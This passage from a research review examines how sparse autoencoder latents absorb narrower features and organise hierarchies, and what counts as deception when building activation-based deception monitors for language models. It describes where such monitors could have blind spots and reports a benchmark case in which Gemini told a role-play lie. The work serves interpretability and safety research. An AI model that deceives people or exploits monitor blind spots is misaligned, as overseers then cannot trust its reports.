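The lying example passes this test. Lying corresponds to the points $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$, and all other texts correspond to $\mathbf{0}$, which is not on the line through those two points. One latent could therefore fire on every lie. A latent that fires on every lie except white lies also passes, because $\mathbf{g}$ is not on the line through $\mathbf{0}$ and $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$. Since the geometry permits both latents, the sparsity penalty determines which one training favors. Zhang and colleagues stress that their theorems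 cover which latents can exist, not which ones training finds.

When the hulls do overlap, requiring several latents to fire together can sometimes separate the concept, because each latent excludes some of the unwanted points. In an artificial test where other clusters surrounded the target cluster, the best single latent reached an F1 of 0.405 and a combination of seven reached 0.887. Combining latents works only if no unwanted point lies inside the concept's own hull. If some honest replies lay between bluffs at cards and false accounts, no such combination could cover both kinds of deception and exclude the honest replies.

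Passing the test on a small sample means little, because activations have thousands of dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to separate a few hundred points nearly always, regardless of their labels.

### Concepts that end up under the wrong parent

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested whether dictionaries preserve the hierarchy of a human taxonomy. They matched each concept to the most selective latent that fires on at least 70% of its cases. They checked whether the latent for a narrow concept, such as words starting with "st", fired within the range of inputs that activate the latent for a broader one, such as words starting with "s". For comparison, they replaced the narrow concept with a random sample of the same size from the broad concept.

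| Narrow concept within broad concept | Nested | Same latent for both | Not nested | No suitable latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two letters within first letter | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Random sample of the letter's words | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list within its group, such as weekdays within time | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random sample of the group's words | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

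Real subcategories were much less likely than random samples to share a latent with their parent, and much more likely to have a latent outside the parent's range. The proportion of non-nested pairs rose from 12% to 63% as the narrow concept got smaller and the dictionary allowed more active latents.

The dictionary organises words differently from people, but the general latent doesn't necessarily fail on them, so the 63% isn't a miss rate. For example, the latent for "t" may well cover words starting with "tw", but so does the latent for "w", which fires on words with a "w" near the start. The "w" latent is more selective in this dictionary, so "tw" ends up under "w". Among first-two-letter concepts whose letter had a latent, 96% were still within that latent's coverage. With more active latents, absorption becomes rarer, while the share measured by the 63% grows.

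The latent for a letter also matched that letter closely in only 5% of cases. More often, it fired on nearly all the words that start with the letter, but on 2.7 times as many words in total, many with the letter in second place. If the same holds for deception, the closest latent might represent something like evasiveness or bad faith, and it would falsely flag text that has that quality but isn't deceptive.

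### Allowing more latents to fire

The simplest remedy is to let more latents be active. This is also consistent with the results of Peng and colleagues, where the lost "a" latent returned in wider dictionaries that had a higher limit on active latents. But the remedy has a drawback, which appears in three dictionaries with 65,000 latents from Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

| Active latents | How often the letter's latents fire when a narrower one does | Precision of the main letter latent | F1 of the main letter latent |
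|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 80% | 0.39 |
| 160 | 91% | 42% | 0.55 |
| 640 | 99% | 16% | 0.19 |

Precision is the share of a latent's activations that fall on words starting with the right letter. At 640 active latents, the letter latents no longer miss specific words, but a typical one fires on at least half the words of about nine different letters. The middle of these three settings has the best F1, but more than half of the activations there are still on the wrong words. An operator who needs a false alarm rate of 1% could not use such a latent as an alarm, at least without a threshold on its activation strength.

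### Nested dictionaries

Other remedies change the training. Bussmann and colleagues named theirs after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE is a single dictionary whose first latents must also work as a smaller dictionary on their own. Training adds up the reconstruction errors for several sizes:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in M}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. Their main dictionary had 65,536 latents and contained smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents.

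Suppose the inner dictionary in the lying example contains only the general latent. If that latent does not fire on white lies, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing on those texts and its squared error is 2, compared with 1 if the latent fires. Since white lies occur in 2% of texts, absorption adds 0.02 to the average error. It reduces the sparsity penalty by only about 0.012λ, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless λ exceeds about 1.7, and a penalty that large would suppress nearly all activity.

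With 40 active latents on average, the absorption rate fell from 49% to 5%, and each letter needed one latent instead of the three needed in the ordinary dictionary. The dictionary explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train. Results on most measures improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while ordinary dictionaries often got worse.

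The example also suggests a subtler problem, which is that a general latent from a small inner dictionary may tilt towards its most common special case. An inner dictionary with a single latent rebuilds the activations best if that latent tilts about 13 degrees from $\mathbf{g}$ towards $\mathbf{s}$, because the activations include those for white lies.

For deception, the latent's position in the nested dictionaries probably matters more. Nesting protects a general latent only if that latent sits in a smaller dictionary than the narrow one. If both are among the last 34,816 latents, which belong only to the full dictionary, the incentive to absorb returns. Training tends to fill the smaller dictionaries with the features that reduce error most, which are mainly common ones, so a rare feature such as deception could easily end up in the last group. This is an inference from the loss function,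 and a researcher could check it by recording which group each deception latent belongs to.

### Latents that depend on a parent

Two designs build a hierarchy into the dictionary instead of only changing the loss. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gave every top-level latent its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 latents. The small dictionary runs only when its top-level latent is active, and it contributes one latent at a time. For example, a latent for marriage had narrower latents for divorce and engagement. The design is based on the idea that a model represents "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A corgi latent is then useful only alongside the dog latent and can't replace it.

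On Gemma 2 2B, this hierarchical SAE absorbed less than an ordinary one in the first-letter test, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. It also rebuilt activations better with little extra compute. It didn't eliminate absorption, probably because one top-level latent can still absorb cases from another. The limit of one narrow latent per parent may work poorly for deception, since a lie can be both polite and about money.

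*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows several levels. A latent can fire only if its parent does, and the loss trains each level to reconstruct the input together with the levels above it. The second requirement is there because unrelated latents can fire together. In one of the paper's dictionaries, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. By co-activation alone, the political latent would count as a kind of time expression. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary dictionaries. Only 3% of the apparent parent–child pairs made sense as a category and its subcategory when the broader latent fired on over 10% of words, compared with 70% when it fired on under 1%. The sensible pairs in the second group included latents for Reuters and CNN under one for news media.

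On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs showed about as little feature absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations more accurately. Their strict structure left more latents that never fire, because a latent gets no training when its parent is inactive. Periodically moving inactive latents to parents that fire more often helped, but some of the remaining parent-child pairs still failed the researchers' own test of relatedness.

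Both designs add a risk for monitoring, because a narrow latent in a tree can't fire unless its parent does. If the parent misses a case for a reason other than absorption, such as weak encoding in the model, every latent below it misses the case too. In an ordinary dictionary, the narrow latent still fires on an absorbed case, so an alarm built from several latents can catch it.

### Penalizing overlap across a batch

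The sparsity penalty looks at each text separately, and Jin and colleagues argue that this is why it rewards absorption. Their remedy, consistency regularisation, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of texts. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar direction and adds up the sizes of the two columns of activations:

$$\rho^2\big(\|Z_1\|+\|Z_2\|\big)$$

The vectors $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ list the first and second latents' activations on every text in the batch. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares, and $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' directions, or zero if that similarity is negative.

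In a batch of 100 texts from the lying example, eight contain only lying and two also contain a white lie. With separate latents, the two columns have sizes √10 and √2, which add up to 4.58. With full absorption, the sizes are √8 and √4, which add up to 4.83. The batch penalty is therefore lower for separate latents even before the weight $\rho^2$ is applied. This weight is 0 for separate latents, whose directions are at right angles, and 0.5 after absorption.

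The weight is necessary. Without it, the sum in this example is lowest, at 4.47, when a third of the general feature's strength moves to the other latent. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers only absorption beyond such a point. In their trained dictionaries, 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs met the condition.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 60 to 120 active latents, the method reduced absorption compared with the same dictionary without it. It also did better than OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises similar directions without regard to how strongly the latents fire. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but, unlike this method, lost some reconstruction quality. The improvement also held in two models with 8 billion parameters.

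Jin and colleagues note that the penalty may suppress distinct features that happen to have similar directions. This is a particular concern for deception, because a model's own lies and a story character's lies might well have similar directions.

### From spelling to deception

General latents also miss specific cases outside spelling. The latent for female words did, and Muchane and colleagues saw signs of absorption between a general latent for ratings and a narrower one for university rankings. Bussmann and colleagues also tested their dictionaries on 35 classification tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news. Matryoshka SAEs beat ordinary dictionaries of the same type at every sparsity level, so they also help with some concepts that depend on meaning. However, these are common topics that people can label with little dispute.

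The derivation is not specific to letters. It requires a general and a specific feature that often occur together at fairly steady strengths, and a dictionary trained with a penalty for using both. A white lie is always a lie, so the two features would occur together if the model represents both. Steady strengths are less certain, and without them training favors absorption less, as it does any combined latent. It is therefore reasonable to expect a deception latent from a very sparse dictionary to miss some specific kinds of deception, but we can't estimate how much it would miss from the rates for letters.

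The derivation suggests that the holes in a general deception latent should tend to fall on fairly common, recognisable kinds of deception, such as flattery or a familiar type of scam. The saving from absorption is proportional to how often the specific feature occurs, and a kind of deception too rare to have its own latent can't have its cases absorbed by one. A probe trained on textbook lies, by contrast, is more likely to miss unusual ones. A team that tests its deception latent only on exotic cases could overlook the holes that absorption makes.

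The first-letter test would be harder to repeat on deception because it relies on a probe that is almost always right. A deception probe could miss the same lies as the latent, and the test would then count no absorption. Zhang and colleagues measured absorption without a probe, using only labels and activations to count the cases in which a narrower latent fired and the general one didn't. In capped dictionaries, this measure correlated with the probe-based one at 0.975. Applying it to deception would require labelled examples of each kind, including white lies, false reports and misleading truths, with enough of each to show whether the general latent fails to fire on that kind.

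## Whether networks and dictionaries prefer a middle level

The sparsity penalty explains why a general latent can miss white lies, but not which level of generality training favours overall. The middle level of a taxonomy works best for people because it lets them predict many attributes with few categories. If training a dictionary or a language model also rewards this, middle-level latents should appear without anyone designing for them.

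### A charge per category or a charge per latent

Category utility and the sparse autoencoder's loss reward nearly the same thing. Suppose a share $p$ of a category's members have some attribute. Someone who guesses whether a member has it, in proportion to that share, is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$. A dictionary that rebuilds every member as the category's average has a mean squared error of $p(1-p)$, half as much. A grouping that helps a person guess therefore lowers the reconstruction error too. Both measures also give more weight to common groupings, category utility through $P(c)$ and the loss by averaging over activations.

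Category utility divides the total gain by the number of categories, whereas the sparse autoencoder's loss penalizes the latents active on each input. The researcher fixes the total number of latents before training, and within that number, a latent that rarely fires adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The invented world of eight kinds of item shows the effect. In a simplified dictionary for this world, exactly one latent fires on each item, always at the same strength, and the dictionary reconstructs the item as the average of the items that latent covers.

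| Width | Grouping with the lowest error | Squared error | Active latents per item | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Superordinate | 2.25 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 4 | Basic | 0.5 | 1 | 1.438 |
| 8 | Subordinate | 0 | 1 | 0.844 |

Every row has the same number of active latents, so the choice between levels depends only on the error, which is lowest at the narrowest level. The dictionary ends up at the basic level only if the researcher happens to give it four latents.

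A real dictionary can use several latents at once, say one for each level. But as with lies and white lies, a single latent for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than separate ones if the attributes occur at steady strengths, so the penalty again favours the narrowest level. When a higher limit on active latents brings the broad ones back, they appear alongside the narrow ones, and the middle level is not preferred.

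### Choosing the width by description length

To choose a width on principle, a researcher needs a measure that charges for it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting the bits needed to send the activations to someone who already has the decoder. For every active latent, the sender has to specify which one it is and how strong it is. With $L_0$ active latents out of $F$, and $B$ bits for each strength, the description length is at most about

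$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 F)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active per token, and 7 bits for the strength of each active latent. It needs about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the model's 768 numbers directly. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Identifying the text takes 1,999 bits and the strength takes another 7, so the total should be 2,006. The GPT-2 dictionary still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and it explains only 93% of the variance, while the two extremes lose nothing.

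The formula penalizes width very little. Doubling a dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 latents raises the number of bits per active latent from 21 to 22, so the change reduces the total number of bits if the number of active latents falls by 5%. Category utility would require the total gain to double. Sending the decoder would also take bits for every latent, which is the closest equivalent to a penalty per category. But the sender transmits the decoder only once, so those bits become negligible over a large dataset, and the formula leaves them out.

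Choosing a level by description length also requires a limit on error. In the eight-item world, naming one of two, four or eight categories takes 1, 2 or 3 bits, so the shortest description always uses the broadest level that meets the limit. A limit of 0.5 on the squared error selects the basic level, and a limit of 0.4 selects the subordinate level. The researcher therefore chooses an error limit instead of a width, and that choice determines the level.

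Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with equal reconstruction error. A dictionary of moderate width gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower dictionaries had latents for small fragments, and the widest had latents for nearly whole digits. The shortest description therefore used parts of a middle size. The experiment didn't test whether dictionaries prefer categories of middle generality, such as chair rather than furniture.

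They did consider generality in a small example about animals and birds, and the same formulas apply to lying. Suppose again that 10% of texts contain a lie and 2% contain a white lie. If the general latent doesn't fire on white lies, as in absorption, describing which of the two latents are active takes 0.544 bits per text. If it fires on all lies, the description takes 0.610 bits, so absorption gives the shorter description in an ordinary dictionary. Firing on all lies gives a shorter description than absorption, at 0.541 bits, only if the state of the white-lie latent is encoded just when the general latent is active. This requires a tree-shaped dictionary and saves less than half a percent over absorption.

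### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

A dictionary can recover only what the language model has learned, so the model's training also matters. In 2004, the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a small network that learned to predict the properties of plants and animals. Its representations first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. Psychologists have long argued that infants' concepts develop in the same order.

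Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained this order with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has one hidden layer, performs only linear operations, and predicts an item's attributes. The explanation starts from a table of which items have which attributes. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the table into patterns, such as the contrast between plants and animals, and gives each a singular value $s$ that measures how much of the table it accounts for. Starting from small random weights, the network learns a pattern in a time of about

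$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the pace of learning and $\epsilon$ is the small initial strength. The network learns patterns with large singular values first, and in hierarchical data those are the broad distinctions. Partway through, it can predict that a salmon flies, because it has learned what animals tend to do but not yet how fish differ from birds. A network without a hidden layer learns all the patterns at about the same time.

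The eight-item world fits this calculation once we add an attribute for each superordinate group. Every item then has five attributes. It shares four with the other member of its basic group, one with each of the two remaining members of its superordinate group, and none with the rest.

| Distinction | Squared singular value | Relative learning time | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | 5 + 4 + 2 × 1 = 11 | 1 | 1.38 |
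| Basic | 5 + 4 − 2 × 1 = 7 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Subordinate | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3.3 | 0.91 |

The learning times leave out the logarithm, which changes slowly. The basic level is the most useful for guessing, yet the network learns the superordinate distinction first. A broad distinction has a large singular value because it involves many items and helps predict the attributes of all the groups below it.

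The network learns the distinctions in this order, and with enough training it learns them all. They still differ in strength afterwards, because the variance of the hidden layer along each pattern is proportional to its singular value. The superordinate distinction is the strongest single one, at 3.3 compared with 2.6 for a basic one. But there are two basic distinctions and four subordinate ones, so the totals are 3.3 for the superordinate level, 5.3 for the basic level and 4 for the subordinate level. The middle level has the largest total only because of how many distinctions this small taxonomy has at each level.

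Such a network can also show a basic-level advantage, depending on the items' attributes. Saxe and colleagues point out that the naming experiments mostly involve older people, so they don't conflict with broad-first learning in infants. Rogers and McClelland explained the advantage partly by the fact that people hear some names more often than others. But people often learn basic categories first even when an experiment controls the frequencies, so Saxe and colleagues looked for a cause in the attributes. When opposite attributes count against each other, the similarity between different basic groups within a superordinate can be −1 instead of 1. If it is, the squared singular values become 7 for the superordinate distinction and 11 for the basic ones, and the network learns the basic level first.

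In a taxonomy of this shape, the reversal requires a chair to be less similar to a table than to a car. Rosch and colleagues' students listed no common attributes for furniture, so a chair may often be about as similar to a car as to a table, but that would only make the two levels about equal.

The theory also predicts that a network may fail to learn some categories at all. In a simple version with separate categories, the condition for learning one is

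$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}} > 1$$

Here $K_o$ of the $N_o$ items belong to the category, and $K_f$ of the $N_f$ attributes are typical of it. Those attributes occur with probability $p$ in members and $q$ elsewhere. With 1,000 items, 1,600 attributes and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items with 40 typical attributes scores 1.26, and the network learns it. With 20 typical attributes it scores 0.63, and the network can't distinguish it from noise. Harmful requests may have little in common besides their outcome, so the broad category could be hard to learn while particular types of harm are easy.

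Language models learn from text rather than tables of attributes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended the argument to language models by using a table of which words can follow which contexts. With sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is the tulip", the largest pattern in the table separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. To derive the order in which these patterns are learned, they assumed an idealised model that can freely adjust its representation of each context.

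In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 linguistic properties across 19 training checkpoints of two small open models from the Pythia family. They measured how strongly the training loss depended on the directions that encode each property. For parts of speech, this dependence peaked once, early in training, but for some other properties it rose again later, even though probes usually kept improving throughout. Models may therefore learn a distinction in several stages, rather than finishing the broad distinctions before starting on narrower ones. However, the 12 properties don't form a taxonomy, so the experiment doesn't directly test the order in which levels are learned.

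### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Trained models do have a hierarchical geometry, which may arise simply from how often words appear near each other. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words appear near each other more often when they are close in WordNet, a database of "is a" relations such as "an owl is a bird". In the paper's curve for a small taxonomy of organisms, the measure of co-occurrence falls by about 71% with each additional step between two words.

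They prove that, in a regular taxonomy, this is enough to arrange word vectors from coarse to fine. The leading direction depends only on how high a word sits in the taxonomy. Later directions split the largest branches first, then smaller ones. Vectors from word2vec, an older method based on co-occurrence, fit the prediction much better than shuffled ones, and so do the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its output words. Co-occurrence also reproduces an earlier finding that the direction from "animal" to "bird" is nearly perpendicular to the direction for "animal". A neat hierarchy in a model's vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the hierarchy when it reasons about birds.

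The order runs from broad to narrow, as in the theory of learning, and the middle level is no exception. But the theory doesn't cover how a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) is trained. The tests also left out ambiguous words, and "lie" is one of the most ambiguous words a monitor could depend on.

### Basic names and nested latents

The best direct evidence for a basic level in models comes from what they write. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) asked Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo to describe the main subject of 28,250 pictures in as few words as possible. Llama's descriptions contained the basic name in 60% of cases and Molmo's in 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, the shares fell to 54% and 49%, similar to the shift seen in human experts.

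This preference is weak compared with that of Rosch and colleagues' students, who almost always gave the basic name, although the pictures and scoring differed. Sawyer and colleagues compared their results with a threshold of 50%, not with the rates for broader and narrower names. They counted a description as basic only if it contained the expected word, so synonyms and mistakes were grouped with the other levels. The expert prompt also used part of a 30-token limit before the description began, which could explain some of the drop. A model could also learn to write "chair" from captions without representing chairs any more cleanly than furniture.

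If latents followed a human taxonomy, the latent for a narrow category should fire only where the latent for a broader one also fires. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, looked for such containment between latents in different layers of Pythia-160M. They called a relation taxonomic if at least four of the eight tokens that most strongly activated one latent were also among the top eight for the other, and predictive otherwise. Of the 916 relations among their most persistent latents and the latents connected to them, 99.6% were predictive, as were 95.2% of the 3,409 other relations. One latent fired on openings such as "Although" and "Despite", and contained latents for odd mixtures of punctuation and common words.

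The test probably misses some real taxonomies. The eight strongest tokens for an animal latent might include no birds, even if the latent fires on every robin. Still, Zhang and colleagues' results for very broad latents agree with the test's, so containment alone is poor evidence that two latents represent a category and its subcategory.

Stecher and colleagues also found that latents active in a wide range of contexts early in training were much more likely to survive. In the smaller model, 43% of the most widely active quarter survived from step 1,000 to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the least widely active quarter. This resembles broad-first learning, but "broad" in this case only means firing on many tokens. Several of the most persistent latents responded to broken characters and fragments of text, which aren't superordinate categories.

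### Single tokens and whole passages

Text length complicates the search for a middle level because models seem to learn short patterns before long ones. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a language model with about 165 million parameters whose writing stayed coherent over longer stretches as training went on. A model can therefore learn broad categories before narrow ones while it is also progressing from short patterns to long ones.

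Standard dictionaries may favour short-range features because they reconstruct each token's activation separately. Suppose the subject of a passage adds 1 to every token's activation in one direction, while each token's own wording adds 3 in a direction particular to that word. On a single token, the wording accounts for nine times as much squared length as the subject, so representing the wording reduces the reconstruction error more. If we average the activations of 128 tokens with different words, the subject still contributes 1, but each word contributes only 3/128, and all the wording together accounts for about 7% as much squared length as the subject.

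Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained dictionaries on such averages, using passages of 32 to 512 tokens and Qwen3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average of the passage it receives. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the neighbouring passage, which makes the exact wording less useful. All the dictionaries had 65,536 latents and were trained on the same billion tokens.

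An AI judge examined 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary. The judge classified 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents as standing for a consistent meaning or function that no surface pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary dictionary. Another test used each dictionary to search for a second passage from the same document that had few words in common with the first. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level dictionary.

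The result most relevant to deception is about backtracking, where a writer abandons a plan and tries another. The word "wait" often signals backtracking, but not in a sentence like "Please wait by the entrance." After the researchers removed the usual cue words, the Mean-Chunk latent for backtracking still detected 66% of cases, while the latents from the two token-level dictionaries each detected under 5%. Deception also depends on how statements relate to each other and to the facts, so a latent trained on passages might detect it better than one trained on tokens. Nobody has tested this, and averaging over a long passage would dilute the signal from a short false claim, as it does for probes.

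These dictionaries capture meaning more than wording, but not necessarily at a middle level of generality. A latent for a whole passage could represent misconduct in general, lying, or only false expense reports.

These objectives do not specifically favour a middle level. Broad distinctions have an advantage while a network learns, sparsity favours narrow combinations, and where a dictionary falls between them depends largely on the researcher's settings. The models' descriptions probably use basic-level names partly because the people who wrote the training text did. In *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, Plisiecki (2026) treats the basic level as a constraint to build into text representations, and suggests testing whether their similarities match human typicality ratings best at that level. A comparable test for latents would need to give consistent results across several dictionary widths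 and limits on the number of active latents.

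## What counts as deception

People mostly agree on which objects are chairs, so a researcher can check whether a chair latent fires in the right places. A deception latent is harder to check because deception depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lacked examples of honest and deceptive model behaviour clear enough to test a detector on. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

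### Lies, misleading truths and mistakes

Suppose a mechanic returns a car whose brakes nobody has tested.

| What the mechanic does | Name | Believes the statement? | Wants to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I tested the brakes" | Lying | No | Yes |
| Says "I had it on the test rig all morning", which is true | Misleading | Yes | Yes |
| Hands over the keys without mentioning the brakes | Concealing | No statement | Yes |
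| Says "The brakes are perfect" with no idea whether they are | Bluffing | Unsure | Yes, about how much the mechanic knows |
| Says "The brakes passed", because a colleague said so | Being mistaken | Yes | No |

Lying, misleading, concealing and bluffing are all ways to deceive, and only some of them require a false statement. Smith and colleagues' definition covers attempts, so a lie that nobody believes still counts as deception. But they note that some researchers define lying as saying something one believes to be false, whatever the purpose. By that definition, a false remark to a friend who knows it is a joke is a lie but not deception.

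*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer list of sixteen types of deception, each defined by a pair of instructions to a model, one honest and one dishonest. For a white lie, the dishonest instruction is to say something pleasant if the truth might disappoint. The table groups the types by what creates the false impression.

| Source of the false impression | Types |
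|---|---|
| A false claim about the subject | Overt lie, white lie, exaggeration, false alarm, hoax, dishonesty under pressure |
| Invented support | Counterfeit (made-up sources), forgery (made-up details or evidence) |
| A false picture of the speaker | Bluff (unfounded confidence), pretense (knowledge the speaker lacks), impersonation (unearned authority) |
| Something left out or swapped | Concealment, partial truth, evasion, trick (answering a related question instead) |
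| Claims that change with the audience | Backstab |

These types overlap, unlike the categories at one level of Rosch's taxonomies, where a chair is never also a table. A doctor who invents a study to comfort a frightened patient both tells a white lie and uses a counterfeit. Motive defines some types, method defines others, and circumstances define "dishonesty under pressure". The types may therefore belong to different taxonomies, as "blue" and "square" do in the example of the coloured shapes.

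Natarajan and colleagues credit their list to the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), edited by Druckman and Bjork. The book's chapter on deception reports a simpler scheme from a 1984 experiment in which Hopper and Bell had 180 American students sort 46 deception words into groups. The results suggested six types: playings, fictions, lies, crimes, masks and "unlies". Playings and fictions formed a broader benign group, and the other four an exploitative one.

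The words differed most in their moral connotations. Students rated "lie" as harmful and "white lie" as somewhat harmless, although none of the definitions above involves harm. If a language model has learned the same associations, it might represent white lies as closer to jokes than to fraud, which would make a single latent for all lies less likely.

### What people call a lie

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested whether the word "lie" has a strict definition or a prototype. They started from three properties of a prototypical lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for every combination of these properties. Sixty-seven Americans decided whether the character in each story had lied, and said how confident they were.

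The National Research Council's account gives some of the stories and results. Moe has eaten a cake and says he hasn't. His statement has all three properties, and everyone called it a lie. Everyone also agreed that a golfer who truthfully blames someone else for stepping on a ball did not lie. Respondents disagreed about Pigfat, who is going to play pool, which his mother disapproves of. He tells her he is "going by the candy store". He believes this because the store used to be on the way, but it has moved. His statement is false and he means to mislead her, but he believes it is true. Of the respondents, 58% said he lied, 37% said he didn't, and 5% couldn't decide.

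People were generally more likely to call a statement a lie if it had more of the properties. Coleman and Kay also compared stories that differed in exactly two properties. They concluded that the speaker's disbelief matters most, the intention to deceive second, and actual falsity least (quoted in the history-of-English blog hellog〜英語史ブログ, 2016).

This order is awkward for a safety monitor. A statement the speaker knows to be false counts as more of a lie than Pigfat's, even if the speaker has no wish to deceive. A model's lines in a role-play can fit that description and may deceive nobody, whereas Pigfat does deceive his mother. If a model's "lie" latent followed ordinary usage, it could respond more strongly to a harmless role-play than to a deception like Pigfat's.

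The respondents judged whether each case was a lie, not how good an example it was, so the study avoids the problem with graded ratings of odd numbers. But the 58% could reflect either firm disagreement among respondents or general hesitation. Each combination also had only one story, so plot details may have affected the answers. For instance, people mentioned how blameworthy the character was, which Coleman and Kay considered typical of lies but not part of the word's meaning.

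Sweetser's *The definition of lie* (2012, first published in 1987) interprets the same data differently. In a simplified world where people talk to share reliable information, a lie is just a false statement. People hesitate to call a joke a lie because truth isn't the point of a joke, and the ordinary rules don't apply. On this account, role-play is a doubtful case because of its setting, even when it has most of the properties of a lie.

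Later experiments challenged the low ranking of actual falsity among the criteria for a lie. When people expected to have to justify their answers, they called a statement a lie more often if it was false than if it was true. When the answer options discouraged them from taking the speaker's point of view, they tended not to call true statements lies, even if the speaker meant to deceive. This dispute matters less for a monitor that reads activations than for linguists, because a model that tries to lie but has its facts wrong will say something true, and its internal state could be the same as in an ordinary lie.

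Other work supports the idea that lying comes in degrees. Cooney asked English speakers about sentences that deceive through a presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted. For example, "I had to take my dog to the vet" presupposes that the speaker has a dog. People were less inclined to consider a sentence a lie when it presupposed something false more weakly, and their ratings formed a continuous range rather than two groups.

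### Which level is basic?

"Lie" is the most plausible basic-level term, but none of these experiments compared the levels directly. "Deception" is a broader category, like "furniture". The National Research Council found it difficult to name features common to all deceptions and fell back on Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. "Lie" adds a speaker, a listener, a statement and the speaker's disbelief in that statement. "White lie" then adds mainly a kind motive and a milder moral judgement.

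That milder judgement might make white lies distinctive enough that people think of them first as "white lies" rather than "lies", just as they think of a penguin first as a "penguin" rather than a "bird". The preferred level may also depend on the language. In a 2018 abstract reproduced on the NSM Approach website, Bert Peeters argued that lying is not a universal category. His examples include Bislama, an English-based creole with no strict equivalent of the verb "lie".

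Rosch's methods could settle the question for a given group of speakers. People would list attributes of deception, lies and white lies, name the behaviour in short stories, and be timed as they confirm that a story contains a lie or a deception. The stories would have to include bluffs, concealment and misleading truths, because otherwise people would favour the word "lie" simply because the stories contained no other kinds of deception. Even a clear result would establish only the level at which people name the behaviour.

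### Hard cases from model research

To apply any of these definitions to a model, a researcher has to say what the model believes. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. They add that beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so knowing two of them helps infer the third. A language model's desires are harder to guess than an animal's, and in plain conversation its only actions are more statements.

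MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a role-play prompt in which the model is an agent guarding secret documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer as fiction, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that the documents were safe. Under MASK's rules this is a lie, even though the President is a character and the only real reader is the person who wrote the prompt.

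Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can change what a model seems to believe. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to talk out of that identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After the MASK prompts, a single request to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The statement "Google didn't make me" could therefore be a mistake under one prompt and role-play under another. It would be a lie only if the model still held the correct belief and meant to mislead the user.

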